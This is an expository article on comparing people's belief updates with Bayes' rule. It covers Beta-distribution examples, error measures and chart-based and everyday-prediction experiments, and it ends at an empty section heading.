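# How closely people's belief updates follow Bayes' rule, on average and individually

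## Bayes' rule and how a person's update is compared with it

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability theory that specifies how confident a person should be in each possible answer to a question after seeing data, given the data and how confident they were before. To compare people's updates with the rule, researchers in psychology, economics and data visualization ask people what they believe, show them data, ask again, and compare the second answer with the one the rule prescribes. When Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, showed participants survey data on 158 people, the participants' pooled answers were close to what the rule prescribes, but most individuals' answers were not. When the data covered 750,000 people, the pooled answers also differed from the rule, because participants stayed far more uncertain than such a large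 sample warrants. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, similarly found in a laboratory experiment with 88 participants that most distortions averaged out across the group, although individuals differed widely.

Reading such results takes a little vocabulary. Suppose the unknown quantity is a proportion θ, the share of workers in some industry who feel that their mental health often affects their work. A person's prior is their probability distribution over the possible values of θ before they see the new data. The likelihood is how probable the observed data would be under each of those values. The posterior is the distribution afterwards, and the one that Bayes' rule yields from a given prior and the data is the normative posterior. The rule reads:

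P(θ | data) = P(data | θ) × P(θ) / P(data)

The posterior probability of a value is its prior probability times its likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities of all values sum to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains the simplest case, in which the evidence rules some possibilities out. Their probability drops to zero and the rest grow by a common factor, so if one remaining possibility was twice as probable as another, it still is. Survey data seldom rule any value out, so the update depends on how probable the data are under each value. If 27 of 158 workers say yes (17.1%), that result is about 17.5 times as probable when the true share is 17% as when it is 25%. Someone who first rated 17% as 1.4 times as plausible as 25% should now rate it about 25 times as plausible.

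### The Beta distribution and a worked example

Doing this separately for every value between 0 and 1 would be laborious, so studies of proportions often describe beliefs with a Beta distribution. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). Its mean m is α/(α+β) and its variance is m(1−m)/(α+β+1), which means that it narrows as the parameters grow. The likelihood of k successes in n independent cases is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k), an expression of the same form. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, and the posterior is again a Beta distribution:

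Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + k, β + n − k)

Updating adds the observed successes to the first parameter and the observed failures to the second, so the parameters act as counts of cases already seen. Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, give the example of someone who guesses that about 10% of residents in assisted living have Alzheimer's disease, with no more confidence than a sample of ten residents would justify. They write this prior as Beta(2, 10), counting α−1 residents with the disease and β−1 without it, so the flat distribution Beta(1, 1) represents no cases. Records in which 420 of 1,000 residents have dementia turn the prior into Beta(422, 590). The 2019 paper uses α and β as the counts, which changes the size of a prior by two cases but does not affect the update.

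Now suppose a person has a Beta(4, 16) prior, with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.087, before seeing the survey of workers. Adding the 27 yes answers to the first parameter and the 131 other answers to the second gives the normative posterior, Beta(31, 147), with mean 0.174 and standard deviation 0.028. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, 0.20, and the survey proportion, 0.171, with weights of 20 and 158 respectively.

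Another person has the same prior and sees the same survey, but reacts as if it had covered 40 workers, 7 of whom said yes. This person ends at Beta(11, 49), with mean 0.183 and standard deviation 0.050. The mean is less than one percentage point off, but the standard deviation is about 75% too large. A researcher who asked only for a best guess would notice very little of this error.

With 750,000 cases at the same rate, the normative posterior has a standard deviation of only about 0.0004, and the prior hardly affects it. If the person still updates as if they had seen 40 cases, they report the same Beta(11, 49) as before, which is now about 114 times too wide.

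| Belief | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beta(4, 16) | 0.200 | 0.087 | 6% to 40% |
| Normative posterior, 158 cases | Beta(31, 147) | 0.174 | 0.028 | 12% to 23% |
| Normative posterior, 750,000 cases | Beta(128169, 621851) | 0.171 | 0.0004 | 17.0% to 17.2% |
| Person who reacts as if to 40 cases | Beta(11, 49) | 0.183 | 0.050 | 10% to 29% |

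### Names for the errors

Because updating is addition, it is easy to write down ways of getting it wrong. Gonzalez-Fernandez puts one weight, γ, on the new data and another, δ, on the prior:

new α = 1 + δ(α − 1) + γk

new β = 1 + δ(β − 1) + γ(n − k)

When both weights equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. If γ is between 0 and 1, the person moves less than the rule requires, which is called underinference or, in older work, conservatism. If γ is above 1, the person moves too much, which is called overinference. If δ is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight, which is called base-rate neglect. The person in the example underinfers, with a δ of 1 and a γ of about 0.25.

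Base-rate neglect would be much harder to detect in the same survey. Someone who ignored the prior completely and weighed the data correctly would end at Beta(28, 132), with mean 0.175 and standard deviation 0.030, almost indistinguishable from the normative posterior. A vague prior has little effect when combined with 158 cases, so researchers have to give people firm priors or small samples to learn much about this error.

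A best guess that has moved too far towards the data is also ambiguous, because either overinference or base-rate neglect can produce it. The spread helps to tell them apart, since counting the data too heavily makes the posterior narrower, while discounting an informative prior makes it wider. Gonzalez-Fernandez gives this as his main reason for asking people for whole distributions. He also treats errors of spread as a separate category, using "underprecision" for a posterior whose variance exceeds the Bayesian one. The posterior in the example is underprecise, with about three times the normative variance. All these labels describe belief changes "as if" the person had applied certain weights, so a γ of 0.25 does not show whether the person misread the chart, distrusted it, or has no feeling for what sample size does.

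### Measuring the distance

The simplest measures subtract the normative value from the person's value. In the example with 158 cases, the error in the mean is +0.009 and the error in the standard deviation is +0.021. It is useful to keep the two errors separate because people can do well on one and badly on the other.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compresses the whole comparison into one number:

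D(p‖q) = ∫ p(θ) ln[p(θ)/q(θ)] dθ

In their 2020 paper, Kim and colleagues describe Kullback–Leibler divergence (KLD) as the information lost when a distribution q represents a target distribution p. It is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. With the normative posterior as p and the person's posterior as q, the divergence in the example is 0.22 for a sample of 158 and 4.2 for a sample of 750,000, although the person holds the same beliefs both times. Researchers usually report the logarithm, "log KLD", because a few people with very odd answers can otherwise dominate an average. Here log KLD is −1.5 for the small sample, negative because the divergence is below 1, and 1.4 for the large one.

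Swapping p and q changes the results a good deal. The same two comparisons then give 0.46 and roughly 6,400, because the calculation averages over the wide range of values that the person still considers possible but that have almost no probability under the normative posterior. The measure also combines errors of centre with errors of spread. Kim and colleagues point out that, for large samples, it can be high even when two narrow distributions have nearly the same centre.

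Implied sample size is easier to interpret. It is the number of observations a Bayesian would have needed to see to move from the person's stated prior to their stated posterior. It is calculated by subtraction, which in the example gives (11 − 4) + (49 − 16) = 40. Kim and colleagues used the measure in 2019 under the name "perceived sample size". That name can mislead, because a person may know that a survey covered 158 people and still update as if it had covered 40. The measure is also sensitive to small reporting errors. If the person in the example had reported the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.040, the implied sample size would have been about 73, so a small slip on a slider can nearly double it. The measure can also be negative when somebody ends up less certain than they began.

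### Two benchmarks

All of these measures require a normative posterior, which in turn requires a prior. In the 2019 and 2020 experiments, the researchers elicit each person's prior before showing any data, so the comparison concerns only the step from old belief to new. Someone who starts from Beta(16, 4), convinced that about 80% of the workers are affected, should end at Beta(43, 135), with a mean of 0.24. If they do, they have followed Bayes' rule exactly, even though their answer is seven percentage points above the survey's figure.

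The other benchmark uses a prior based on real-world data. Kim and colleagues contrast their method with a study in which the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as human lifespans. The study compared these predictions with those of a model whose prior came from historical records. If such records showed that proportions of this kind follow Beta(4, 16), the right answer to the survey would be Beta(31, 147) for everybody, and the person who started from 80% would end up almost seven percentage points off.

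A person can pass one test and fail the other. Matching the world's frequencies takes accurate background knowledge as well as sound updating, so a lack of knowledge can look like poor updating. A person needs only sound updating to be consistent with their own prior, but this test depends on how well the elicitation captured that prior. If their real prior is firmer than the one they reported, they will seem to underreact to the data even if they updated correctly.

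Philosophers have a related dispute about which priors are acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, which often means spreading belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Scoring people against their own priors fits the subjective view. The frequency benchmark fits neither view, because meeting it requires knowing facts that coherence and freedom from bias cannot supply.

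### Why Bayes' rule is the standard, and what it takes for granted

An old argument for the rule is based on betting. A person who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Together the bets cost $105 and return $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they have extended the argument from beliefs held at one time to the way beliefs change. Critics reply that a confident person may still dislike betting, and that losing money is a practical fault, which doesn't show that the beliefs themselves are faulty.

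The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes later arguments for Bayes' rule that appeal to accuracy. In these arguments, a person plans, before looking at the data, what to believe after each possible result. Beliefs are scored by their closeness to the truth with a "strictly proper" measure, under which any set of probabilities has a better expected score than any rival set when the expectation is calculated from the first set. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that the plans with the highest expected accuracy, judged by the person's own prior, are exactly those that follow Bayes' rule. Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew proved a stronger result under slightly stronger assumptions. If a person plans to update differently, some other combination of prior and plan has a better total score whatever turns out to be true. But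 Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow showed that if rationality permits people to be averse to risk in a way that ordinary expected utility forbids, the argument from expected accuracy leads to a plan that differs from Bayes' rule.

The accuracy arguments don't require the prior to match the world, so they support scoring people against their own priors. They do assume that the person learns the evidence with certainty and that the evidence is true. In a survey, that might hold for the statement that 27 of 158 respondents said yes. Drawing a conclusion about the whole industry from that count requires a likelihood. The Beta calculation uses one with particularly strong assumptions, namely that every respondent is an independent draw with the same probability of saying yes and that nobody has tampered with the figures. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that such a model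 treats the prior and the data as equally credible unless the modeller builds in possible bias.

Doubt about a survey's method often matters little when the sample is small, but it can account for nearly all the remaining uncertainty when the sample is very large, because sampling error shrinks as cases accumulate and doubt about the method does not. Suppose a Bayesian with the Beta(4, 16) prior thinks the method could be off by about three percentage points in either direction. After 750,000 answers, their standard deviation would still be nearly 0.03, about 65 times what the simple calculation gives. Part of what looks like a failure to appreciate large samples may therefore be doubt about the method, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from the numbers alone.

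## Experiments that ask for beliefs before and after a chart

The simplest way to get a prior for the comparison with Bayes' rule is to tell participants what it is. Wu, Xu and colleagues did this in a pilot experiment about fictional companies, reported in *Towards a Bayesian Model of Data Visualization Cognition*. Sales had a 60% chance of rising each month at a "strong" company and a 40% chance at a "weak" one. Participants learned how many out of every 100 companies were strong, looked at a chart with 15 monthly changes in a tea company's sales, and used a slider to give the probability that this company was strong. If sales rose nine times and fell six times, the data are about 3.4 times as probable for a strong company as for a weak one. Bayes' rule then gives 77% for someone told that half of all companies are strong, and 27% for someone told that one in ten are.

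Individual answers were off by 20% on average, but the signed errors averaged almost zero. Errors can cancel like this even when a group is wrong about nearly every chart. The priors were 10%, 50% and 90%, so a group whose answers were always too close to 50% would be too high when the correct answer was low and too low when it was high. Participants had also done three practice rounds with feedback on the correct answer, and they were given the priors, so the experiment did not test how people revise beliefs they already hold.

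### Study 1: fifty people and one chart

Kim and colleagues asked people for their own priors. In Study 1 of their 2019 paper, 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, estimated the proportion of women in the tech industry who feel that mental health often affects their work. They gave the most likely value, and then the probability that the true proportion was within a quarter of that value on either side (between 15% and 25% for someone who chose 20%). Participants then saw the survey result as a grid of small human figures, a format common in newspapers, and answered both questions again.

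The researchers converted each pair of answers into the Beta distribution that best matched both. A most likely value of 20% with a 50% probability for the interval gives roughly Beta(6.5, 23), which is equivalent to evidence from about 30 cases. A probability of 60% would raise that to about 46 cases.

Kim and colleagues report a survey size of 747 but do not state how many people the chart shown to participants in Study 1 represented. In Study 2, they reused the same data and chart and gave the sample size as 158. Since the question concerned only women, the most likely explanation is that 747 people took the survey and the chart covered the 158 women among them. The sample size affects how certain the participants should have become, because a sample of 747 would make the normative posterior only about half as wide as a sample of 158 would.

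Only 2 of the 50 participants ended within one percentage point of the most likely value under their own normative posterior. Another 22 ended too close to the survey figure, and 17 stayed too close to their prior. The remaining 9 moved away from the survey figure, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule for any Beta prior.

One percentage point is a strict tolerance for people who tend to answer in round numbers. If the normative answer is 17%, both 15% and 20% miss it by more than that. Repeating the figure on the chart could also count as an error. Among people who typed their answers in Study 2, the average prior had a mean of 36% and carried as much weight as data from about 30 cases. Someone with this prior should end near 20% after seeing the survey, so repeating the chart's 17% would count as giving the data too much weight. Some of the 9 people who moved the wrong way may have been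 confused, but someone whose prior was already close to the survey figure could also end up further from it through a small slip in either answer.

Errors in the mean centred roughly on zero, and 95% fell between −0.16 and +0.58. The upper end comes from a few people who gave values far above what their prior and the data implied. Errors in the standard deviation were also around zero but tended towards too much uncertainty.

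Kim and colleagues then built an aggregate posterior by separately averaging the α and β values of all 50 individual posteriors. They averaged the priors in the same way and added the survey counts to get the normative posterior for the group. The KL divergence (KLD) between these two distributions was 0.11, and the log KLD was −2.18. For individuals, the mean KLD was 3.31 and the mean log KLD was 0.52.

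They interpret this contrast using the sampling hypothesis, the view that people judge from a few draws from a probability distribution instead of the whole distribution. Someone who draws only two or three values from their posterior will often be inaccurate, but the errors should largely cancel across a group. The results fit this account, but they would also fit careless slider settings or any other error that is roughly as likely to push answers up as down, so Study 1 cannot establish that people sample.

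### Study 2: four ways of asking and two sample sizes

Asking for a single most likely value might have led people to consider only one possibility, and so produced the signs of sampling. Kim and colleagues therefore compared four elicitation methods in Study 2. Two ask for a few separate values, one asks for a full distribution, and the interval method from Study 1 falls between these approaches.

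| Method | What the participant does | How the researchers fit a Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical samples | Marks five possible values, one at a time, by clicking icons in a grid, and rates confidence in each from 0 to 100 | Match the mean and variance of the values, weighted by confidence |
| Typed samples | Types five possible values and rates confidence in each | Same as for graphical samples |
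| Interval | Gives the most likely value and the probability of a range around it | Search for the closest match to both answers |
| Balls and bins | Places 100 balls in bins that each cover five percentage points | Match the mean and variance of the balls |

Suppose someone thinks of only two values, 20% with a confidence of 70 and 33% with a confidence of 30. The weighted mean is 23.9% and the weighted standard deviation is about 6 percentage points. These roughly match a Beta(12, 38) distribution.

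Five values are too few to estimate a spread reliably. If they were random draws from a bell-shaped belief distribution, their variance could easily be an eighth of the true variance or nearly three times it. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore appear to differ greatly in certainty. This matters much more for individual results than for the average of a large group.

The study had 800 participants, 100 for each combination of method and dataset. Half saw the survey of women in tech. The others saw data on 750,000 residents of assisted living centres in the United States and estimated how many had Alzheimer's disease or another form of dementia. At the end, participants had to pick the range that contained the observed proportion (0–30%, 30–60% or 60–100%), and Kim and colleagues kept recruiting until 800 people had answered correctly. This check excluded people who had ignored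 the proportion, but it did not test whether participants had noticed the sample size.

With the small sample, much as in Study 1, individuals missed their normative posteriors in both directions, while the aggregate posterior, computed from averaged parameters, was consistent with approximate Bayesian updating. With 750,000 cases, the errors in the mean were still roughly symmetrical around zero, but nearly everyone reported too large a standard deviation. Because nearly all of these errors were in the same direction, averaging could not remove them, and the aggregate posterior also missed the normative one.

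The elicitation method made little difference. People who used balls and bins gave slightly more consistent answers and were slightly less prone to overstate their uncertainty about the large dataset. But 110 of these 200 people tried to build a symmetrical shape more than three bins wide, or over 15 percentage points. Many may have been drawing what they thought a distribution should look like.

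The two datasets differed in topic as well as size. People might know less about dementia than about mental health at work, or hold firmer opinions about it, and either could affect how they respond to data. Kim and colleagues therefore reran the study with the sizes switched, using 720,000 cases for the tech survey and 150 for assisted living. The excess uncertainty again appeared with the large sample, so the topic cannot explain it.

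### Reacting to 750,000 people as if to fifty

The implied sample sizes show that participants gave the extra data little weight. For the survey of 158 people, the mean implied sample size was 212 and the median was 41. For the 750,000 residents, the mean was 360 and the median was 52. The second sample was more than 4,700 times as large as the first, but the median implied size rose by only about a quarter.

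The means and medians differ so much because a minority of participants became extremely certain. The typical participant updated too little even with the small sample, reacting to 158 people as if to about 40. Because the aggregate posterior averages α and β, it reflects the mean of 212, which is partly why the group came out so close to Bayes' rule.

Some of the methods could not have recorded a belief as certain as 750,000 cases would justify. With balls and bins, the most certain answer puts all 100 balls in one bin. If the fit spreads them evenly across that bin, a proportion near 40% yields a belief only as certain as about 1,150 cases would justify. The interval method has an even lower limit in practice, because someone who answers 40% and is 99% sure of the range from 30% to 50% gets a belief equivalent to about 160 cases. People who typed the same value five times left no spread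 to fit, and Kim and colleagues assigned them a flat distribution. If they applied this rule to posteriors too, they would have recorded people who were completely certain as knowing nothing about the proportion.

These limits probably do not explain the main result. Every method could record values well above the median of 52, and over 85% of the people who gave separate values provided usable distributions.

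The chart may have obscured the sample size. Each icon in the assisted living chart stood for 600 residents, so about 1,250 icons represented 750,000 people. Kim and colleagues told participants the scale, but they acknowledge that the chart did not show the sample size directly and that this may partly explain participants' insensitivity to it. In their third study, they tested whether an animated chart conveyed sampling error better. But misreading the icons cannot fully explain the insensitivity, because someone who took each icon for one person should still have reacted as if the sample were about 1,250 people.

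People may also have doubted the survey's method. A Bayesian who reacts to a huge sample as if it contained 52 cases must think the method could be off by about seven percentage points (one standard deviation). To react to 158 cases as if they were 41, the same person would have to think it could be off by about five points. A fairly steady distrust of surveys could therefore produce implied sample sizes that hardly change between the two datasets. Kim and colleagues mention that future studies could elicit trust in the source, but they did not measure it.

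They favour a psychological explanation, an insensitivity to sample size that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. They also cite non-belief in the law of large numbers, which means acting as if even a huge sample could miss the true rate by a wide margin. The blog post *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?* (2021) describes a strong tendency to discount sample size in another task, where people used charts to judge whether a treatment prevented disease. The post also gives non-belief in the law of large numbers as only one possible cause. Urn experiments can separate these explanations better, because participants know how the experimenter drew the sample.

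### Do the stated priors mean anything?

Comparing people's updates with Bayes' rule would be pointless if they made up their priors on the spot. Kim and colleagues tested this by checking how well different priors predicted people's posteriors. They used the Watanabe–Akaike Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data; lower scores are better. A Bayesian model with each person's own prior scored 2315.7, while models with the group's average prior or a flat prior both scored 3159.8. Each of the weaker models predicts the same posterior for everyone who saw the same data, which may be why their scores are identical.

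The large difference shows that a person's stated prior helps predict their later answer, but not that the person combined the prior with the data as Bayes' rule requires. People who like wide ranges or high numbers may use them both times, which would also make the first answer a good predictor of the second. A comparison with a model in which people do not update at all would also have been useful.

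Each participant in these studies updated only once, so we cannot tell whether someone who reacted to 158 cases as if there were only 40 does so habitually or misplaced one slider. Participants also worked online, where the researchers could not see how carefully they read the chart, and were paid one dollar regardless of accuracy. In Study 2, the whole task took them 4.8 minutes on average. More effort might have brought individuals closer to Bayes' rule, but the design cannot test this.

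### Beliefs about correlations

Further studies used the same before-and-after design to measure beliefs about how strongly two things are related. In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement*, Karduni, Markant and colleagues (2020) asked each person about several pairs of variables and included the missing comparison with a model of no updating. Correlations run from −1, where one variable always falls as the other rises, through 0, where there is no linear relationship, to +1. Participants rotated a line to show the correlation they thought most likely, then widened or narrowed a cone around it to cover the "plausible alternatives".

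Karduni and colleagues first checked this "Line + Cone" method against a slower one, in which 92 participants picked the more likely of two lines 100 times for each pair of variables. The researchers inferred a belief distribution from these choices. Across five pairs of variables, such as income and stress, the correlations between the two methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 for the best guesses and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the widths of the distributions.

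Karduni and colleagues take this as support for their method because nine of the ten correlations were statistically significant. But even a correlation of 0.45 means one measure accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the other. A low correlation is less worrying when nearly everyone holds the same belief, as people probably do about the weight and price of diamonds. Still, the two methods often produced different results when they should have captured the same belief in the same person, so part of any individual's distance from Bayes' rule is likely to be measurement error.

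In the main experiment, 212 people gave beliefs about ten pairs of variables before and after seeing scatterplots of 100 points each. The first five were plain scatterplots. On the other five, different groups saw an added line for the most likely correlation, a line with a cone for its 95% interval, or an animation of lines from that interval. Karduni and colleagues compared the final beliefs with three predictions:

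- a Bayesian who starts from the participant's own prior
- a Bayesian who starts from a flat prior and so relies entirely on the data
- a person who keeps their prior and does not update

The Bayesian model with a flat prior fit best overall. With plain scatterplots, it predicted people's best guesses more accurately than the Bayesian model that used their own priors, and both did better than assuming no updating. When the researchers compared whole distributions using KL divergence, however, the flat-prior model did no better than assuming no updating, and the model with personal priors did worse. People had moved their best guesses towards the data, but neither model accurately predicted their uncertainty.

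Most participants already expected roughly the correlations they were shown, and 100 points leave little uncertainty, so priors could have little visible effect. Karduni and colleagues therefore tailored the data to each participant in another experiment with 267 people. They generated each scatterplot, of either 10 or 100 points, from a correlation that was 0.25 or 1.0 away from the participant's best guess. Someone who expected +0.6 might see data generated from −0.4. The flat-prior model again fitted best overall. The model with personal priors did about equally well only when people saw a cone together with data that contradicted their prior.

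This pattern could reflect base-rate neglect, but it could also come from participants copying the charts. The added lines and cones showed the answer a Bayesian with a flat prior would give, and participants then reported their beliefs by setting a very similar line and cone. Anyone who copied the picture would match the flat-prior model perfectly. Every chart in the experiment with tailored data included a line, a cone or an animation of this kind. The plain scatterplots don't have this problem, but they provide evidence of prior neglect only for best guesses.

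Karduni and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people were less certain at the start than their cones indicated. The apparent neglect could then be correct updating from a belief that the cone failed to capture. They also found that people became more uncertain after seeing 10 points than after seeing 100, even when the chart showed only a line. People therefore take sample size into account over this range, though they still ended up less certain than the Bayesian models predicted, as in the studies of proportions.

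### When people resist the data

In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) found that people gave the data too little weight. In their first experiment, 222 participants each updated their beliefs about 24 pairs of variables after seeing a scatterplot, bar chart or icon chart based on 7, 15 or 30 cases. The researchers measured how far each sample's correlation differed from the one expected under the process that generated the sample, and how far this difference moved people's answers from the truth. For each unit of difference, participants' answers moved by 14.3 points on the study's error scale, compared with 18.8 points for a Bayesian with the same priors and 31.4 for a Bayesian with a flat prior.

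The instructions may account for some of the difference from Karduni and colleagues' results. Koonchanok and colleagues warned participants that samples, especially small ones, could be noisy, and told them they could decide how much to adjust. They also displayed each person's prior next to the data and did not draw a line through the points. These choices make it easier to keep an earlier belief. How an experiment presents the task may therefore strongly affect whether people seem to neglect their priors or cling to them.

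Participants gave larger samples more weight. The same departure from the truth moved them by 9.4 points when the sample had 7 cases, 13.3 when it had 15, and 20.2 when it had 30. They were still too certain after seeing these small samples of a few dozen cases or fewer. Their stated uncertainty was off by about a third of the plausible range, compared with a quarter for a Bayesian with the same priors. People who saw 750,000 cases were far too uncertain.

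Individual answers also varied more than differences in priors can explain. People's errors had an estimated standard deviation of 13.9 points, compared with 9.8 for a Bayesian starting from each person's own prior. Koonchanok and colleagues attribute the extra variation to noise in reading the charts and setting the sliders.

Their main finding was that people came closer to the truth than either Bayesian when the sample was misleading. When the sample departed from the truth by 0.4, as 14% of samples did or exceeded, people's answers were 1.7 times closer to the truth than those of the Bayesian with the same priors. When the sample was faithful, that Bayesian was 2.1 times closer than people were. The comparison favours people who stick to common opinion, because the researchers set the "truth" for each pair by averaging the beliefs of 61 other online workers. Where common opinion is wrong,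 the same resistance to data would make people less accurate. In a second experiment, with 148 people and only scatterplots, the Bayesian with people's priors was on average about twice as accurate as they were, whether the relationships were more or less uncertain.

### Updating correctly on part of the data

All of these comparisons assume that the person took in the whole chart. Zhang, He and Bhatia (2022), in *Information sampling explains Bayesian learners' biases in correlation judgment*, questioned this assumption by tracking where people looked. In two laboratory experiments with 109 and 103 students, each participant viewed 40 scatterplots of 100 points for three seconds each and rated each plot's correlation from 0 to 9. As in earlier research, participants underestimated the correlation, especially at intermediate strengths, and more so for wide plots than for tall ones.

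The students mostly looked at the middle of the cloud of points. In a long, narrow cloud, the points at the two ends provide much of the evidence for a correlation, and the middle alone looks rounder. Zhang and colleagues fitted a Bayesian regression in which each point counted less the further it lay from where the person was looking. The regression reproduced both the underestimation and the difference between wide and tall plots. When they gave all points equal weight, the general underestimation disappeared.

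*Information sampling and Bayesian belief formation in statistical judgment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to four experiments with 421 participants in total, using artificial and real data. A Bayesian model given only the visual information each person had gathered predicted their judgments and biases with high accuracy. The researchers also modelled where people would look, and the two models together reproduced all the patterns in the judgments.

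If the same happens with other charts, a person may update correctly and still miss the normative posterior, because the researcher calculates it from data that the person only partly saw. Kim and colleagues propose a different kind of sampling, in which people draw a few values from a distribution in their own minds rather than from the points on a screen. Both kinds could produce individual errors, but looking mainly at the centre of a plot pushes almost everyone's estimate in the same direction, so averaging over a group would not remove that error.

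The eye-tracking experiments provide less evidence about how people use what they already believe. Zhang and colleagues did not elicit priors, but gave every simulated learner the same one, centred on 0.45, the average correlation in the plots. The plots had no labels or numbers, so the students had no opinions about the subject to draw on. The students also struggled to tell correlations of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 apart, while the simulated learners could do so from the same eye movements, so selective looking does not account for all of the students' errors.

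In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See*, Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022) found that when a scatterplot had a familiar subject, people's estimates of the correlation leaned towards what they already believed about the variables. The conference abstract *Repeated Encoding Opportunities Mitigate Belief-Based Bias in Correlation Estimation* summarises later eye-tracking work in which people's gaze predicted the size of this bias only during the first 1.5 seconds of viewing.

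This effect complicates the comparison with Bayes' rule, which treats the prior and the data as separate inputs. If a person's prior has already influenced how they read the chart, it counts when they look and again when they update. Their final belief will then stay too close to the prior, even if they correctly weigh the prior against what they think they saw. Researchers who record only the beliefs before and after the chart would classify this person as underinferring. To locate the error, they would also have to ask what the person thought the chart showed.

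## Predictions about everyday quantities

The chart experiments compared people with their own priors, while an older line of research takes the prior from real-world records. That research led to a dispute over whether good group answers show that individuals know a lot or only that their errors cancel out. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how long a man who is now 39 will live, or how much a film that has taken $10 million so far will earn in total. Each student made one prediction about each of five quantities, given one of five possible starting numbers for each. For films, these were 1, 6, 10, 40 and 100 million dollars. The instructions asked for intuitions and discouraged complicated calculations.

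### From one number to a prediction

Let T be the unknown total and t the amount so far. For the prior, Griffiths and Tenenbaum used the actual distribution of T in public records, including the earnings of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems and the reigns of 126 pharaohs. For the likelihood, they assumed a person comes across the event at a random point, so every value of t from 0 to T is equally probable. The likelihood of any particular t is then 1/T, or zero if T is smaller than t. This favours short totals. For example, a quoted line is ten times as likely to be line 5 in a 10-line poem as in a 100-line one.

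The posterior is the prior multiplied by 1/T and rescaled. The model's prediction is the posterior median, the value that the true total is equally likely to be above or below. How this prediction changes with t depends on the shape of the prior.

Film earnings roughly follow a power law: most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. The prior on a film's total earnings T is proportional to T^(−γ), and multiplying it by 1/T gives T^(−γ−1). If the film has earned t so far, the probability that its total exceeds x is then (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half gives a prediction of 2^(1/γ) × t, a fixed multiple of the amount so far. For films the multiple is about 1.5, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.7.

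Pharaohs' reigns roughly follow an Erlang distribution, proportional to T × exp(−T/β), which rises to a peak and then falls exponentially. Multiplying by 1/T cancels the factor T and leaves a plain exponential. The expected remaining time therefore doesn't depend on how long the reign has already lasted, t, and the prediction is t + β × ln 2. With β = 9.34, which fits the records, the prediction is t + 6.5 years.

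Life spans, excluding infant deaths, roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The predicted life span for someone of age t stays near the mean until t approaches it, and then remains a little above t.

| Shape of the prior | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (life spans, film running times) | Near the mean at first, later slightly above t | A man of 18 or 39 will live to about 75 |
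| Power law (film earnings, poem lengths) | A fixed multiple of t | $40 million so far becomes $60 million |
| Erlang (pharaohs' reigns, terms in the US House of Representatives) | t plus a constant | 11 years so far becomes 17.5 years |

Using the wrong curve leads to absurd answers. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that the film rule would predict a life span of 15 years for a 10-year-old girl and 112 years for her 75-year-old grandfather.

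These predictions are optimal only if the 1/T likelihood is right, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum adopt it for simplicity. It applies if someone picks a film and then a random point in its earnings. If someone instead considers every film that ever reaches $40 million, they learn only that the film's total is at least that much, so the likelihood is the same for every total above $40 million. With the same power law, the median prediction would then be about $106 million instead of $60 million. The question given to the students doesn't specify which assumption is correct.

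### Where the medians matched the records

The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the model's for life spans, film running times, film earnings, poem lengths and representatives' terms. They were also close for cake baking times, which follow an irregular distribution. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did not fit the model to these answers, and the medians followed differently shaped curves for different quantities. The results therefore count against both the view that people ignore priors and a simpler Bayesian rule that uses the same vague prior, proportional to 1/T, for every quantity. That rule always doubles t, so it would predict that an 18-year-old man will die at 36.

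The students' median predictions for pharaohs' reigns had the right shape but were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, compared with about 16 for the Erlang curve fitted to the records. A prior with a median of 30 years adds 12.4 years to the reign so far, almost twice as much as the fitted curve does, and it closely reproduced the students' predictions. The predictions seem to have been too high because students overestimated typical reigns, perhaps by reasoning from modern monarchs and not allowing enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt.

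With the students' own beliefs in place of the true prior, the comparison describes how they may have reached their answers instead of testing their accuracy. *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (Tauber, Navarro and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers should distinguish these two uses of Bayesian models.

Researchers disagree about how long people really wait in telephone queues, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the prior that best fitted the students' answers. This was a power law, which predicts a total wait about a third longer than the time already spent on hold. Because the prior was chosen to fit the answers, the good fit doesn't measure how accurate they were. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also had to drop a question about how long marriages last, because 52% of the students answered "forever".

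Each student gave one answer per quantity, so all of these matches are for groups of students. Each quantity had between 126 and 197 usable answers, or roughly 25 to 40 for each starting number. Large individual errors could cancel out within a group of that size, as in some of the chart experiments.

### Two memories instead of a distribution

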